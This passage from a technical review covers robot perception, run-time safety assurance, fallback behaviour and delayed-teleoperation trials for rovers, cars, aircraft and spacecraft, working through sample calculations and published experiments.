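| Synthetic Moon, then full retraining | 92.7% | 90.5% | 93.5% | 54.8 MB |
| Synthetic Moon, then all adapters | 89.7% | 90.0% | 91.5% | 6.1 MB |
| Synthetic Moon, then most useful adapters | 89.5% | 80.3% | 90.6% | 0.8 MB |

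The synthetic images helped most where real ones were scarce. With full retraining, they added 7.3 percentage points on the lunar data (36 photographs), 6.5 on MarsData-V2 (835) and 2.6 on AI4Mars (about 18,000). The lunar figures are uncertain, however, because the 36 photographs had to be used for both training and testing.

Update size would matter greatly underwater, where a 10 kbit/s acoustic link would take 12 hours to send the full model but only 11 minutes to send the smallest set of adapters. The table gives the size of that set for MarsData-V2. On AI4Mars, the smallest set scored almost ten points lower than all the adapters together.

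Durai and Doran propose a similar method for Mars. The rover would keep one general model that never changes, and engineers would send a small module for each new task. Their boulder module is 2.9 MB and the general model is 85 MB. They estimate that storing the module's numbers less precisely would shrink it to 0.76 MB, but they have not yet measured how much this would reduce accuracy.

All these updates require labelled images from the new place, so a robot must use the unadapted model on its first drive there. Olivi and colleagues' results show that this model can score close to chance.

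### Letting the robot label its own images

A wheeled robot can create some labels simply by driving. Chiu and colleagues used about 500 sols, or Martian days, of Perseverance's driving, covering 45 km and 43,000 images. The rover estimates its movement in two ways, from the turning of its wheels and from what its cameras see. If p is the estimated position and d the distance according to the wheels,

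slip = ‖p_wheels − p_cameras‖ / d_wheels

If a rover's wheels turn far enough to travel 1 m but the cameras show it moved only 0.7 m, the slip is 0.3. Chiu and colleagues matched the wheel tracks to images taken before the rover drove there, so each patch of ground got a label without a human annotator.

Severe slip was so rare that a model trained simply to predict the amount would mostly have learned to predict low values. They therefore first trained it to rank patches by how much the rover slipped on them. It also learned to relate images to the rover's tilt, suspension and acceleration. A final stage predicts a low, a middle and a high estimate of slip, and the danger score is

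max(q₉₀ − q₁₀, q₅₀)

where q₅₀ is the middle estimate and q₉₀ − q₁₀ the gap between the high and low ones. Ground gets a high score if the model expects slip or is very unsure.

The test used 35 held-out sols and counted pixels as dangerous if they showed protruding rocks or had slip values in the highest tenth. Of the pixels that the model marked as dangerous, 83.5% were dangerous, and the model found 69.5% of all dangerous pixels. This was better than the three existing methods in the comparison.

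Slip labels exist only for ground that the rover crossed. Operators and the rover's planner avoided the ground they judged worst, so the training data identifies that ground only as places the rover did not drive. If they also avoided some harmless ground, the model may learn to treat harmless ground as dangerous.

### Choosing which images to send home

When a link can carry only a few images, the robot can select the ones most worth labelling. *Active Reward Learning for Co-Robotic Vision Based Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments* (2020) proposes this for undersea vehicles. The vehicle sends representative images, a scientist rates how interesting they are, and the vehicle uses the ratings to plan its route. *Label Less, Learn More* (2026) describes a similar design for satellites, in which a large pretrained model helps interpret unlabelled images and people label only the most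 informative ones.

Robots can also ask a person to label only parts of an image. In *Active Learning of Robot Vision Using Adaptive Path Planning* (2024), the robot selects a few pixels for a person to label, favouring informative ones that differ from each other. It adds its own labels from a map that combines its earlier views, using only the places where the map's labels are fairly certain. The robot's labels worked best alongside the human ones when it added only a few per image.

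These methods are weakest against confident mistakes. A vehicle that classifies a cable as kelp with high confidence is unlikely to request a label for it, and may add the wrong label to its own training data. Engineers could reserve part of the link's capacity for images chosen at random. These would be less informative on average, but they could reveal high-confidence errors. They would also give a fair estimate of the robot's error rate, which images selected for difficulty cannot.

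### Recognising unfamiliar scenes

A robot that can detect when a scene is unlike its training data could slow down, stop or ask for help. Genilotti and colleagues tested seven methods that learn only from ordinary images and score how unusual a new image is. PatchCore, the best on Mars images, stores descriptions of small patches from ordinary images. It gives a new image a high score if its patches are very different from all the stored ones.

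The Mars test used small sections of Curiosity's images. The training set had 9,302 ordinary sections, and the test set had 426 ordinary and 430 unusual ones. The unusual sections showed things such as meteorites, mineral veins and drill holes. PatchCore reached an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.5 for guessing. An AUROC of 0.81 means that an unusual section received a higher anomaly score than an ordinary one 81% of the time.

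In a more realistic test, only 5% of the sections were unusual. The AUROC hardly changed, because it compares unusual and ordinary sections in pairs and does not depend on how many of each there are. But the average precision, the share of alarms that are correct averaged over possible alarm thresholds, was only 0.16, so on average about five in six alarms were false. If a Mars rover stopped at each alarm and waited for an answer, every false alarm would delay it by at least 8 minutes.

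Genilotti and colleagues then mixed some unusual images into the training data, as might happen when nobody checks every image. PatchCore's AUROC on Mars images fell to 0.40, worse than guessing, because it had stored the unusual patches as normal. Another method, PaDiM, lost only 0.02 on the same images. On lunar images, PatchCore's AUROC barely changed, from 0.65 to 0.64, probably because small craters altered only a few patches.

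These tests measure whether an image is unusual, not whether the robot will misread it. A rover may safely drive around a meteorite it has never seen but get stuck in sand that looks ordinary. Chiu and colleagues' danger score avoids part of this problem by treating uncertainty about slip as a hazard. But their comparisons do not include a version without the uncertainty term, so it is unclear how much the term helped.

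### Detection on compressed images

The robot can analyse its original images, but people and computers at the other end of a low-bandwidth link often receive compressed ones. Kim, Song and Park (2026), in *TERA*, measured how well a detector finds sea animals in such images. They shrank underwater photographs to 256, 384 or 512 pixels on the longer side, then compressed them to between 0.3 and 1 bit per pixel. At 10 kbit/s, the smallest version of a 4:3 photograph takes about 1.5 seconds to send and the largest about 20 seconds.

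One study left the detector unchanged and trained two networks to compensate for damaged images. The first corrects the pixels. The second compares the detector's internal signals before and after that correction and adjusts those signals further. Training aimed to reproduce the detector's response to the original photograph.

The score, which runs from 0 to 100, combines how many animals the detector finds, how many it reports wrongly and how accurately it locates them. On the compressed images, it rose from 37.7 to 50.0 in one dataset and from 31.5 to 41.3 in the other. The method also remained competitive with a retrained detector on images in a compression format that neither had seen in training.

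The second dataset comes from RUOD. It contains 34,447 labelled animals, nearly the same number as the 34,433 that Wille and colleagues counted before the relabelling, so it is probably missing the same labels. If the detector finds an unlabelled scallop in the repaired image, the test counts it as an error. The true benefit of the repair could be larger or smaller than the measured benefit.

Sonar images may tolerate the loss of fine detail better. In *Self-Supervised Compression and Artifact Correction for Streaming Underwater Imaging Sonar* (2025), detection was about as good on images that kept only the coarse structure as on the originals. Even with the best method, the detector found only 58% of the objects.

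### What average scores hide

If 1% of the pixels in a test show dangerous rocks, a model that marks everything as safe is 99% accurate and misses every rock. Balanced accuracy would expose this failure, but it still weights all errors within a class equally. Drawing the borders of many rocks slightly too small can mislabel as many pixels as missing one rock completely, although only the missed rock is likely to cause a collision.

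Goh and colleagues' pretrained network was 91.1% accurate overall when trained on 161 labelled images, but they report that neither of their networks found an acceptable share of the big rocks when trained on fewer than about 3,200. The overall figure includes two classes that matter little for the next metre of driving, the rover's own body and everything more than 30 m away. With more than 3,200 training images, the pretrained network found about 90% of big-rock pixels, but only two of the 322 test images contained big rocks.

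An average over conditions can be just as misleading. Wille and colleagues found that underwater detectors, like human annotators, did much worse in some conditions than in others. A vehicle tested in clear, bright water and then used in dark, crowded scenes may make far more errors than its average score would predict.

Durai and Doran kept only images with boulders, so their test does not measure how often the model would detect boulders on ground that has none. Most of these benchmarks also score each image separately, so the scores do not reflect that a misread image can lead the robot to terrain where its perception is even less accurate, or that a later image can reveal the mistake in time.

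### How much an error-free test proves

Even a perfect result on a small test leaves room for a dangerous error rate. If a model misreads a share p of all images, the chance that it gets n independent images right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

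p ≈ 3/n

Even if a system makes no errors on 300 test images, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%. A single error would raise that upper bound to about 1.6%. If a Mars rover had an independent 1% chance of misreading each new image pair, the chance of at least one misreading during a signal round trip would be 12% when Mars is closest to Earth and 55% when it is farthest away.

For rare hazards, n is the number of test images that contain the hazard. A model that handled all 322 AI4Mars test images correctly would have an upper bound of 0.9% on its failure rate for images in general. Only two of those images contain big rocks. The approximation fails for such a small number, but the exact equation gives a bound of 78% for images with big rocks. For the boulder dataset, which has four test images, the bound would be 53%.

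Showing that a model misreads fewer than one image in 10,000 would require testing it on 30,000 images without an error. A rover recording one image pair per metre would have to drive 30 km to collect them, two thirds of the distance covered in Chiu and colleagues' dataset, and someone would have to check each of the model's answers.

The images must also be independent, but consecutive images from one drive often show the same rocks. If 300 images came from 10 places, and the model was either right on every image of a place or wrong on every one, n would be 10 and the upper bound 26%. Durai and Doran, like Chiu and colleagues, reduce this problem by testing and training on images from different sols, but images from the same sol can still resemble each other. The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test, so 300 correct readings of bedrock provide no evidence about the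 model's accuracy on sand.

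## Proofs and tests of designs that stay safe without a human reply

Even a perception system that misreads one image in a thousand will sometimes steer a robot towards danger, and a distant human will often see the mistake too late. Engineers therefore try to build robots that can make a wrong decision or receive no reply without causing harm. Mathematical proofs support some of these designs, and experiments or flight tests support others. For several, the only public evidence is written requirements and companies' descriptions of their own vehicles.

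### Refusing outdated commands

A remote operator's command fits the scene the operator saw. To keep the robot from carrying it out in a different scene, engineers can attach an expiry time and a list of preconditions, which are facts that must still be true when the robot acts. The command "pass the parked van on the left" might expire after 4 seconds and require an empty left lane. The robot obeys only if

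current time − time of the picture ≤ L, and every precondition holds now

where L is the command's lifetime. If the operator's software copies the picture's timestamp into the command, the robot can measure the age with its own clock.

The lifetime depends on how fast the scene can change. Suppose the car's path passes 3 m from people on the pavement, who walk at up to 1.5 m per second. Someone could be in the path 2 seconds after the camera took the picture. In the earlier robotaxi example, the reply took effect after 2.5 seconds, so a car with a 2-second lifetime would reject every reply. A longer lifetime is safe only if the car checks for pedestrians itself. On Mars, a command about rocks can stay valid for days, but the rover's battery charge and position may change in the meantime.

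Robots can accept old stop commands wherever stopping is safe, because a late stop command usually just wastes time. A late "go" command can cause a collision.

May Mobility, which runs driverless passenger vehicles, describes both kinds of check in a letter published together with Interiano's. Its system blocks expired commands, and the vehicle can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion if road conditions require it. In the letter, May Mobility does not say how long a command stays valid or how often its vehicles refuse one.

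Hambuchen, Bluethmann and colleagues, in *Towards Supervising Remote Dexterous Robots Across Time Delay*, describe Robonaut, a NASA humanoid for work outside a space station that checks conditions throughout a task. Its supervisor wore a virtual-reality helmet and gloves and reached for objects in a simulated copy of the workplace. Software used the start of each movement to guess which handrail the supervisor wanted, then sent the robot a short command along with the probability that the guess was right. A program on the robot decided whether the guess was good enough, and queued accepted commands while the robot was busy.

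Robonaut then grasped the handrail using its own cameras and touch sensors. It checked whether it could reach a good grip, whether the sensor readings matched proper contact and whether it was holding the rail. If any check failed, it reported an error. During the grasp, the arm yielded to contact forces above 11 newtons. The table compares this automatic grasp with direct control.

| Method | Time | Highest contact force |
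|---|---|---|
| Direct control, no delay | 25 s | 117 N |
| Direct control, 2-second round-trip delay | 48 s | 137 N |
| Automatic grasp | 35 s | 28 N |

The automatic grasp was faster than direct control with the delay, and its highest force was a fifth as large. But the handrail was fixed, so the trial did not test whether the robot would refuse a command after the scene had changed. Preconditions also protect only against changes that someone thought of. If a loose cable had slipped behind the rail, the grasp might have passed every check and damaged the cable.

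### Keeping enough room to stop

The simplest protection against a missing reply is a local layer, a program on the robot that can always stop it. At speed v, with a reaction time t and braking b, the robot needs a distance of

D = vt + v²/(2b)

A car at 10 m/s that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 2 + 12.5 = 14.5 m to stop. If it waits 2.5 seconds for a human to tell it to brake, it needs 25 + 12.5 = 37.5 m.

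Solving the equation for v gives a speed limit:

v ≤ √(b²t² + 2bD) − bt

where D is now the length of clear road that the car can see. With 14.5 m of clear road, the car can drive at 10 m/s if it brakes by itself, but only at 4.7 m/s (17 km/h) if it relies on the human. A Mars rover with the same view that relied on Earth to stop it would have to stay below 3 cm per second at the shortest signal round trip and 0.5 cm per second at the longest, even if people on Earth decided instantly.

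A short proof shows how the speed limit can guarantee that the car is able to stop in time. Suppose the car starts with a braking path that ends on clear road, and accepts a new movement only if it would still have such a path afterwards. Otherwise, it brakes along the path it already has. At every step, the car can therefore stop before reaching anything that stands in its way, whatever its planner or a remote human suggests.

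The proof assumes that the brakes work as expected and that obstacles stand still. On a slippery road where the car can brake at only 2 m/s², it needs 27 m to stop instead of 14.5 m. A cyclist riding towards the car at 5 m/s covers 13.5 m in the 2.7 seconds it takes to stop on a dry road, so the car needs 28 m of clear road. Road hidden behind a parked van doesn't count as clear, because a child may step out from there.

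The local layer also has to keep working when the rest of the robot fails. If it runs on the same computer as the planner, one software crash can disable both.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

Braking is too crude for a robot that flies or balances, so run-time assurance extends the same principle to these robots. A complicated controller, such as a neural network, runs the robot while a monitor checks its actions. Before that controller can cause harm, the monitor hands control to a simple one that engineers have verified. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. Recent designs such as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) draw on work by the computer scientist Lui Sha, including the article *Using simplicity to control complexity*.

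Let S be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the robot safe, and let R be all the states the robot could reach before the next check. The switching rule is

if R lies entirely inside S, the complicated controller continues; otherwise the simple one takes over

For the car, the simple controller brakes, so S contains every state with enough room to stop. Suppose the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the car can accelerate at up to 2 m/s². Before the next check, the car could travel about 1 m and reach 10.2 m/s, and it would then need about 15 m to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch when the gap is about 16.1 m. If it waited until the gap was 14.5 m, the car could have too little room to stop by the next check.

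A robot that starts inside S can never leave it under this rule, as long as the model used to calculate R and S is correct. The proof does not depend on how the complicated controller works, so engineers can use a neural network that nobody can verify, provided that they verify the monitor and the simple controller. The monitor can wait for a larger margin before it returns control, to avoid rapid switching.

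Finding S is the difficult part. One equation is enough for a braking car, but a humanoid's state includes the position and speed of every joint. The guarantee is false if S is too large, and if S is too small, the simple controller takes over so often that the robot gets little done.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) compares Simplex with other forms of run-time assurance. Filters that solve an optimisation problem to correct each command need more computing power, and the commands can chatter, or jump rapidly between values. Designs that blend two controllers are hard to verify because control passes gradually between them. Calculating the reachable states while the robot moves also takes a lot of computation, and the calculated set tends to grow larger than the true one. The paper therefore favours Simplex for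 robots with limited computers and little time. However, its own method is a version of Simplex, and blending had worked well in an earlier flight test.

### Barrier functions and a fighter jet

A control barrier function h measures how far a robot is from breaking a limit. It is positive while the robot is within the limit and zero at the limit. The barrier condition is

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. The closer the robot gets to the limit, the more slowly it may approach.

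If a robot is d metres from a cliff, with h = d and α = 0.5 per second, its speed towards the cliff may be at most αd, which is 5 m/s at 10 m, 1 m/s at 2 m and zero at the edge. If the condition always holds, h(t) is at least h(0) · e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. A safety filter can therefore pass on any command that satisfies the condition and replace any other with the nearest command that does.

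The car's brakes may be too weak to keep it within the condition. At 40 m from the cliff, the condition allows 20 m/s, but a car that can brake at no more than 4 m/s² needs 50 m to stop from that speed, so it will break the condition and go over the edge. Engineers have to choose h so that the robot can always satisfy the condition with its actual brakes, motors or wings, which is hard for a machine as complex as an aircraft.

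In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) avoid this difficulty with a backup manoeuvre, which for their aircraft is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. The computer simulates the turn from the aircraft's current state. It then calculates a safety value h, the smallest margin to any limit during the turn or the margin by which the aircraft completes the turn, whichever is smaller. As long as h is not negative, the aircraft can still turn away in time.

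The system, called Guardrails, then mixes the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) · pilot + λ · backup,  with λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how early the backup begins to take effect. If h is a time in seconds and β is 1 per second, the backup provides 5% of the command at h = 3 and half of it at h = 0.7. When h reaches zero, λ reaches 1 and the aircraft follows the backup alone, which keeps it within the limits. For negative h, λ stays at 1. The mathematical guarantee covers any reasonable stream of pilot commands, so it would hold for a remote pilot whose commands arrive several seconds late.

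In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails at Edwards Air Force Base in California on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 with a human pilot aboard. Guardrails passed all 14 tests over five flights. In one test, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet (6,900 m) and then descend below 18,700 feet (5,700 m), and Guardrails kept the aircraft between those limits. In earlier outdoor tests, a small drone flying at over 100 km/h stopped before it reached a virtual fence.

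Another test limited the acceleration that the pilot feels to 4 g, four times normal gravity. The pilot pulled hard on the stick to demand much more. Guardrails never commanded more than 4 g, but the measured acceleration exceeded the limits by fractions of a g. The model behind the guarantee rules out any overshoot. It leaves out wind and treats the aircraft as a point that always flies exactly where its nose is pointing.

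The pilots were trying to defeat the system, so the tests were harder than ordinary flying. But the limits were simple numbers, such as an altitude, which the aircraft could compare with its instrument readings. No test required the system to recognise an obstacle in a camera image, the kind of task at which many robots are weakest.

### Fallback states

Once a robot has avoided an immediate danger, it needs a fallback state in which it can wait for help. A spacecraft's fallback is safe mode, in which the computer stops scientific work, switches off nonessential equipment, turns the solar panels towards the Sun and listens for commands. A spacecraft with enough power and a steady temperature can stay in this state for days or weeks, so even a long communication delay does little harm. This assumes that the spacecraft can still find the Sun and receive signals from Earth.

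The equivalent for a driverless car is the minimal risk condition, which the engineering association SAE International defines as a stable, stopped condition. A car enters it when it cannot or should not continue its trip. In the letters to Senator Markey, Motional states that a car that loses its connection during remote assistance moves to or stays in a safe position and stops. If remote staff cannot solve the problem, the company may send someone to the car. Nuro, another developer of driverless vehicles, states that its vehicles also enter a safe state after a total loss of connection. Neither letter includes test results.

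A minimal-risk fallback can still leave considerable risk. A car is safer on the shoulder than in a traffic lane, but one with failing sensors may not be able to get there. A fallback that is harmless for one car can also cause trouble when many cars use it at once, as when driverless taxis blocked streets during a power outage in San Francisco.

Drones use lost-link procedures. Typically, the drone waits briefly for the signal to return, climbs to a preset height, flies to a preset point and lands. It must therefore always keep enough energy for

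waiting time + distance / (airspeed − headwind) + landing time

Suppose the drone is 3 km from its landing point, flies at 10 m/s and allows one minute each for waiting and landing. It needs energy for 7 minutes without wind and for more than 10 minutes against a headwind of 4 m/s. If its energy calculation leaves out the wind, the drone may turn back too late. The preset route must also be free of obstacles and other aircraft.

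Many military drones have a much worse fallback. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that most uncrewed systems depend on a continuous link to an operator, and that most of those crash or drift off course when they lose it.

### When stopping is dangerous

A stopped car can become an obstacle. A lorry at 25 m/s, with a driver who takes 2 seconds to react and brakes at 4 m/s², needs 128 m to stop. If a driverless car has stopped just beyond a bend and the lorry driver first sees it from 100 m away, the lorry will hit the car unless the driver can swerve. After a failure on a motorway, a driverless car therefore needs enough working sensors, steering and power to leave the traffic lane.

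An aeroplane's wings produce lift only while it is moving, so its fallback has to be a safe manoeuvre, such as the turn that Guardrails uses. When the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up. But an aeroplane can circle only until its fuel runs out, so before then it has to reach a runway where it can land without help.

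A lander can wait even less, because its engine has to cancel gravity while it hovers. Each second of hovering uses the fuel needed to change the lander's speed by as much as local gravity would in that second. On the Moon, hovering for one 2.56-second round trip, plus 2 seconds for a human to decide, uses enough fuel to change the lander's speed by about 7 m/s. On Mars, hovering for the shortest round trip of 8 minutes would use enough to change it by about 1,800 m/s, roughly half the speed of a low orbit. No lander could carry that much fuel just to wait for a reply.

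A spacecraft's usual safe mode would be dangerous during a landing, because turning towards the Sun could point the engine in the wrong direction. For such phases, engineers give robots spare computers and sensors that take over immediately after a fault, so that the robots keep operating. A robot can also check its equipment before the point of no return and postpone the descent if something is wrong. Similarly, a car can wait to enter a railway crossing until there is room on the other side.

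In each case, the robot needs at least one fallback it can reach from where it is, using only the equipment that still works. Standing still meets that requirement only where the robot can safely remain.

### Authorising actions in advance

An operator who won't be able to reply in time can often make decisions before contact ends. They can approve what the robot may do, set limits on area, time, speed or energy, and specify responses to particular events. An undersea vehicle's orders might be to map one square kilometre of seabed, circle once around any wreck it finds, and surface when its battery falls to 30%.

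Ten events that may or may not happen can combine in 1,024 ways, and nobody can write a separate plan for each. A limit such as "stay inside this square" is simpler because it applies whatever happens. The robot can choose its own steps within the limits. In NASA's Remote Agent experiment, a spacecraft similarly planned its own actions to reach goals set by people.

May Mobility's vehicles use a similar division. They drive themselves within behaviour the company has approved in advance, and remote staff approve or suggest choices that may go beyond it. Run-time assurance can enforce numerical limits, such as the altitude limits in the F-16 tests, but it can enforce an instruction such as "avoid anything fragile" only if the robot can recognise fragile objects.

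Advance authorisation is especially controversial for weapons, because a mistake can kill people and an enemy may cut the link. The main US policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to complete an engagement within time, area and other limits that match the intentions of commanders and operators. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. If the link is down, such a weapon cannot get that input, so it must end the engagement.

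As long as the engagement stays within those limits, the 2023 text does not explicitly require an autonomous weapon to stop just because it has lost contact. It lists degraded communication as a cause of failure, and designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* explicitly barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting and engaging targets by themselves when communication was degraded or lost, unless an authorised person had already selected those targets. The 2023 version omits this rule but still defines semi-autonomous weapons as ones intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected.

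A weapon intended to choose its own targets after losing contact therefore counts as autonomous under the 2023 version. Senior officials must approve it before development and again before use, with exceptions for some defensive and non-lethal weapons. The change is smaller than it appears, because the 2012 version also let senior officials approve weapons that did not follow its lost-communication rule.

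Lost contact is also one reason for building autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit them, and that they could operate where degraded or blocked communication may prevent traditional systems from operating.

The rules may already have changed again, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that, according to CSIS. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes it as an order to rewrite the directive.

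The directive requires realistic tests, including against opponents who take countermeasures, but this requirement does not show that any particular weapon works. Authorising an attack in advance also relies on the facts behind the decision remaining true. A commander may authorise an attack on vehicles in an area where only military lorries are driving, but ambulances may arrive an hour later. A tight time limit reduces this risk, but the weapon still has to distinguish ambulances from military lorries.

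### Asking for help with a safe default

A robot can also ask a human and prepare for silence. It sends a question, decides what it will do if nobody answers, and sets a deadline:

deadline = time until the last safe moment − time needed for the default action

Suppose a driverless truck travelling at 20 m/s detects that the road ahead is closed and that the last exit is 400 m away. It will reach the exit in 20 seconds and needs 5 seconds to change lanes, so it can wait 15 seconds for advice before taking the exit. That is probably long enough, since Waymo says such exchanges take a matter of seconds. If the truck detects the closure only 100 m before the exit, it has no time to wait and should take the exit before requesting advice.

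The robot's default action has to be safe without a human reply, so "continue unless someone objects" is a poor default when continuing may be dangerous. Over a broken link, the robot cannot tell whether a silent human agrees or never received the question.

Even with a safe default, asking may not be worthwhile. Let q be the chance that the answer lets the robot do better than its default, B the time this would save, and c the time spent waiting. Asking saves time on average only if

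qB > c

Suppose a Mars rover can drive around a doubtful patch of ground in 30 minutes, and there is a 50% chance that people on Earth would tell it to drive straight across, which takes almost no time. Asking saves an average of 15 minutes of driving, but the answer takes 18 minutes, with 8 for the shortest signal round trip and 10 for people to decide. The rover should therefore take the detour without asking, unless it has other work to do while it waits.

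Driverless-car companies often design the car to take a default action, such as stopping, before it asks a human for help. In Motional's example, a car encounters unusual traffic controls at a pick-up and drop-off area. It recognises the situation, stops, and sends a remote agent a description and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, and the car checks its surroundings again before moving. Because the car has already stopped, a slow answer causes inconvenience rather than a collision, provided it stopped in a safe place. Aurora's trucks also use a default, since a safety requirement covers cases where a specialist does not respond "for whatever reason".

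Motional also states that remote assistance has never caused or contributed to a crash or near miss. It does not say how many requests its cars have made, so nobody can calculate a rate from this statement. The design also depends on the robot noticing when it needs help without raising too many false alarms. Even the best detector in Genilotti and colleagues' test on Mars images had difficulty doing this.

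### When the perception or the model is wrong

All these guarantees hold only if the robot perceives its surroundings correctly and the engineers' model matches the real robot. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that uncertain perception, incomplete models and unfamiliar conditions "inevitably leave a residual assurance gap" after design and testing. The paper proposes closing the gap with run-time assurance, using a Simplex architecture. But part of the gap remains because the run-time monitor also relies on sensors and a model, and it will not brake for a rock it cannot detect.

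Engineers can allow for small errors by adding a margin. Suppose the car may be moving 5% faster than it measures, may overestimate the gap by 1 m, and may brake at only 3 m/s² instead of 4 m/s². The distance it has to keep at a measured 10 m/s then rises from 14.5 m to 21.5 m. The overshoot in the F-16 test is also a small error, and a limit set slightly below 4 g would have allowed for it. But a margin covers only errors up to the assumed size, and no margin helps if the car fails to detect an obstacle.

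A monitor that guards against missed obstacles can use simpler perception than the main controller, which has to distinguish cyclists from pedestrians and predict where each will go. The monitor only has to detect whether something solid is within stopping distance. *Perception Simplex*, an earlier study that *Synergistic Simplex* cites, applies this idea to driverless cars. It aims for collision avoidance that engineers can verify even when the main obstacle detection fails.

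A second detector helps most when it fails at different times from the first. If each misses one obstacle in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle only once in a million. Testing the combined system to that level would take about 3 million error-free trials under the 3/n bound, against about 3,000 for each detector. But if both use the same camera and fog blinds it, they fail together, and the rate of joint misses could be close to one in 1,000. Engineers therefore also have to test for shared causes of failure, and may choose different sensors, such as a camera and a radar.

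Some checks don't require the robot to interpret the scene. A rover can measure its tilt and wheel slip, and an arm can measure the force on its hand. Robonaut's arm yielded to contact, which would limit the force even if its cameras had misjudged the handrail's position. These measurements reveal a perception error only after the robot has met the hazard. A car's bumper sensor would detect a pedestrian too late to prevent a collision, but a rover that drives at 3 cm per second and checks its wheels every 10 seconds will travel at most 30 cm into soft sand before it detects the slip, and may still be able to back out.

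## Trials in space and in the field

A simulator contains only the problems its programmers thought of, so it can't fully test how a robot copes with delay. Since the 1990s, space agencies and ocean researchers have tried ways of dividing the work between a distant human and a real robot. The table lists the main trials.

| Trial | Round-trip delay | What the humans sent |
|---|---|---|
| ROTEX, 1993 | 6–7 s | movements tried out on a simulated arm |
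| ETS-VII, 1997–1999 | about 7 s | arm movements, some with force feedback |
| Remote Agent, 1999 | about 11 min | goals |
| ROKVISS, 2005–2010 | about 20 ms | joystick movements with force feedback |
| ANALOG-1, 2019 | 0.77–0.85 s | driving commands, and arm movements with force feedback |
| SHARC, 2021 | probably at least 0.5 s | targets for an undersea arm |
| Surface Avatar, 2022–2025 | about 0.8 s | tasks or direct commands, as the astronaut chose |
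| AI-planned Perseverance drives, 2025 | about 40 min | a complete route |

### Robot arms in orbit

The ROTEX robot arm experiment flew inside the Space Shuttle *Columbia* in the spring of 1993. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) had built a small six-jointed arm into a closed cell in the Shuttle's laboratory. The arm assembled a lattice, exchanged a plug-in unit and caught a floating object. Astronauts could steer it from on board, and operators in Germany controlled it with a delay of 6 to 7 seconds.

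The operators on the ground moved a simulated arm on a predictive display. The simulation included the gripper's laser rangefinders and force sensors, so an operator could move the simulated gripper to the right position and record what its sensors would measure there. The real gripper then adjusted its position until its sensors gave the same readings. If a part was 3 mm from its position in the simulation, the arm could correct the difference without waiting for the operators in Germany.

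Computers on the ground tracked the floating object in the delayed pictures and calculated where it would be when their commands arrived. This works well in weightlessness because an object drifts at a nearly constant speed until it touches something, but an error of 1 mm per second in the estimated speed would put the gripper 7 mm off after 7 seconds. The arm caught the object, but the trial did not test what would happen if the object hit a wall during the delay. The engineers also knew the shape of everything in the cell.

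Japan's ETS-VII satellite, launched in November 1997, had a 2-metre arm mounted on its exterior. Operators in Japan controlled the arm through an American relay satellite. It exchanged an equipment box and handled a small truss, both designed for the experiment.

ETS-VII could also release a smaller satellite and dock with it again automatically. In August 1998, thruster problems repeatedly interrupted the approach, and the two satellites stayed apart for about three weeks before they docked. When an approach failed, the larger satellite backed away to a safe distance, so a trial meant to test docking also tested the fallback.

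In November 1999, Imaida, Yokokohji and colleagues used ETS-VII to test force feedback with a delay of about 7 seconds. Operators followed a sloping surface with the arm and put a peg into a hole without any picture, guided only by the delayed forces on the handle. They performed better with these forces than when a screen displayed the same measurements.

Control theory explains why this was possible despite the delay. The damping that keeps the handle stable resists motion in proportion to the handle's speed. With the same virtual spring as in the earlier ROTEX calculation, a 7-second delay requires only 1.75 newtons of resistance at 1 mm per second. Force feedback can therefore still help an operator who moves very slowly, provided the object does not move.

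ROKVISS, DLR's arm on the International Space Station, used a direct link to avoid the long delay. It had two joints and a metal finger, and stayed in orbit from 2005 to 2010. An operator in Germany moved a joystick and could feel the finger slide along a curved edge or pull on a spring.

This direct link worked only while the space station was above the German ground station's horizon, which was less than ten minutes per pass. A relay satellite gives much longer contact windows, but the signal has to travel farther. ROKVISS therefore suited short tasks that needed a sensitive touch. The trial also tested how well the joints lasted in space. Because the arm had only two joints, the trial could not show whether an operator can do repair work this way.

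### A spacecraft that made its own plans

In May 1999, NASA used its probe Deep Space 1 to test Remote Agent, a program that planned and carried out the probe's activities without waiting for commands. The probe was about 96 million km from Earth, and a signal took almost 11 minutes to travel there and back.

Remote Agent had three parts. A planner turned goals from Earth, such as taking pictures for navigation or running the ion engine, into a timetable. An executive carried out the timetable by sending commands to the equipment. A diagnosis program compared the sensor readings with a model of the probe and looked for faults that could explain any difference. Engineers tested Remote Agent by feeding in false signs of faults, including signs that a camera would not switch off. The planner then made a new timetable that left the camera on.

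On the second day, Remote Agent failed to stop the ion engine when it should have, because two processes in its executive had deadlocked, each waiting for the other. One process had checked for a message, found none, and paused until one arrived. But the message came in the brief gap between the check and the pause, so the process missed it and kept waiting.

The probe itself was healthy, and the ground team stopped the experiment. Engineers found the error and wrote a correction, but decided not to send it because the deadlock was unlikely to recur and changing the software was also risky. On 21 May, they ran a shorter, six-hour plan, which met the remaining objectives.

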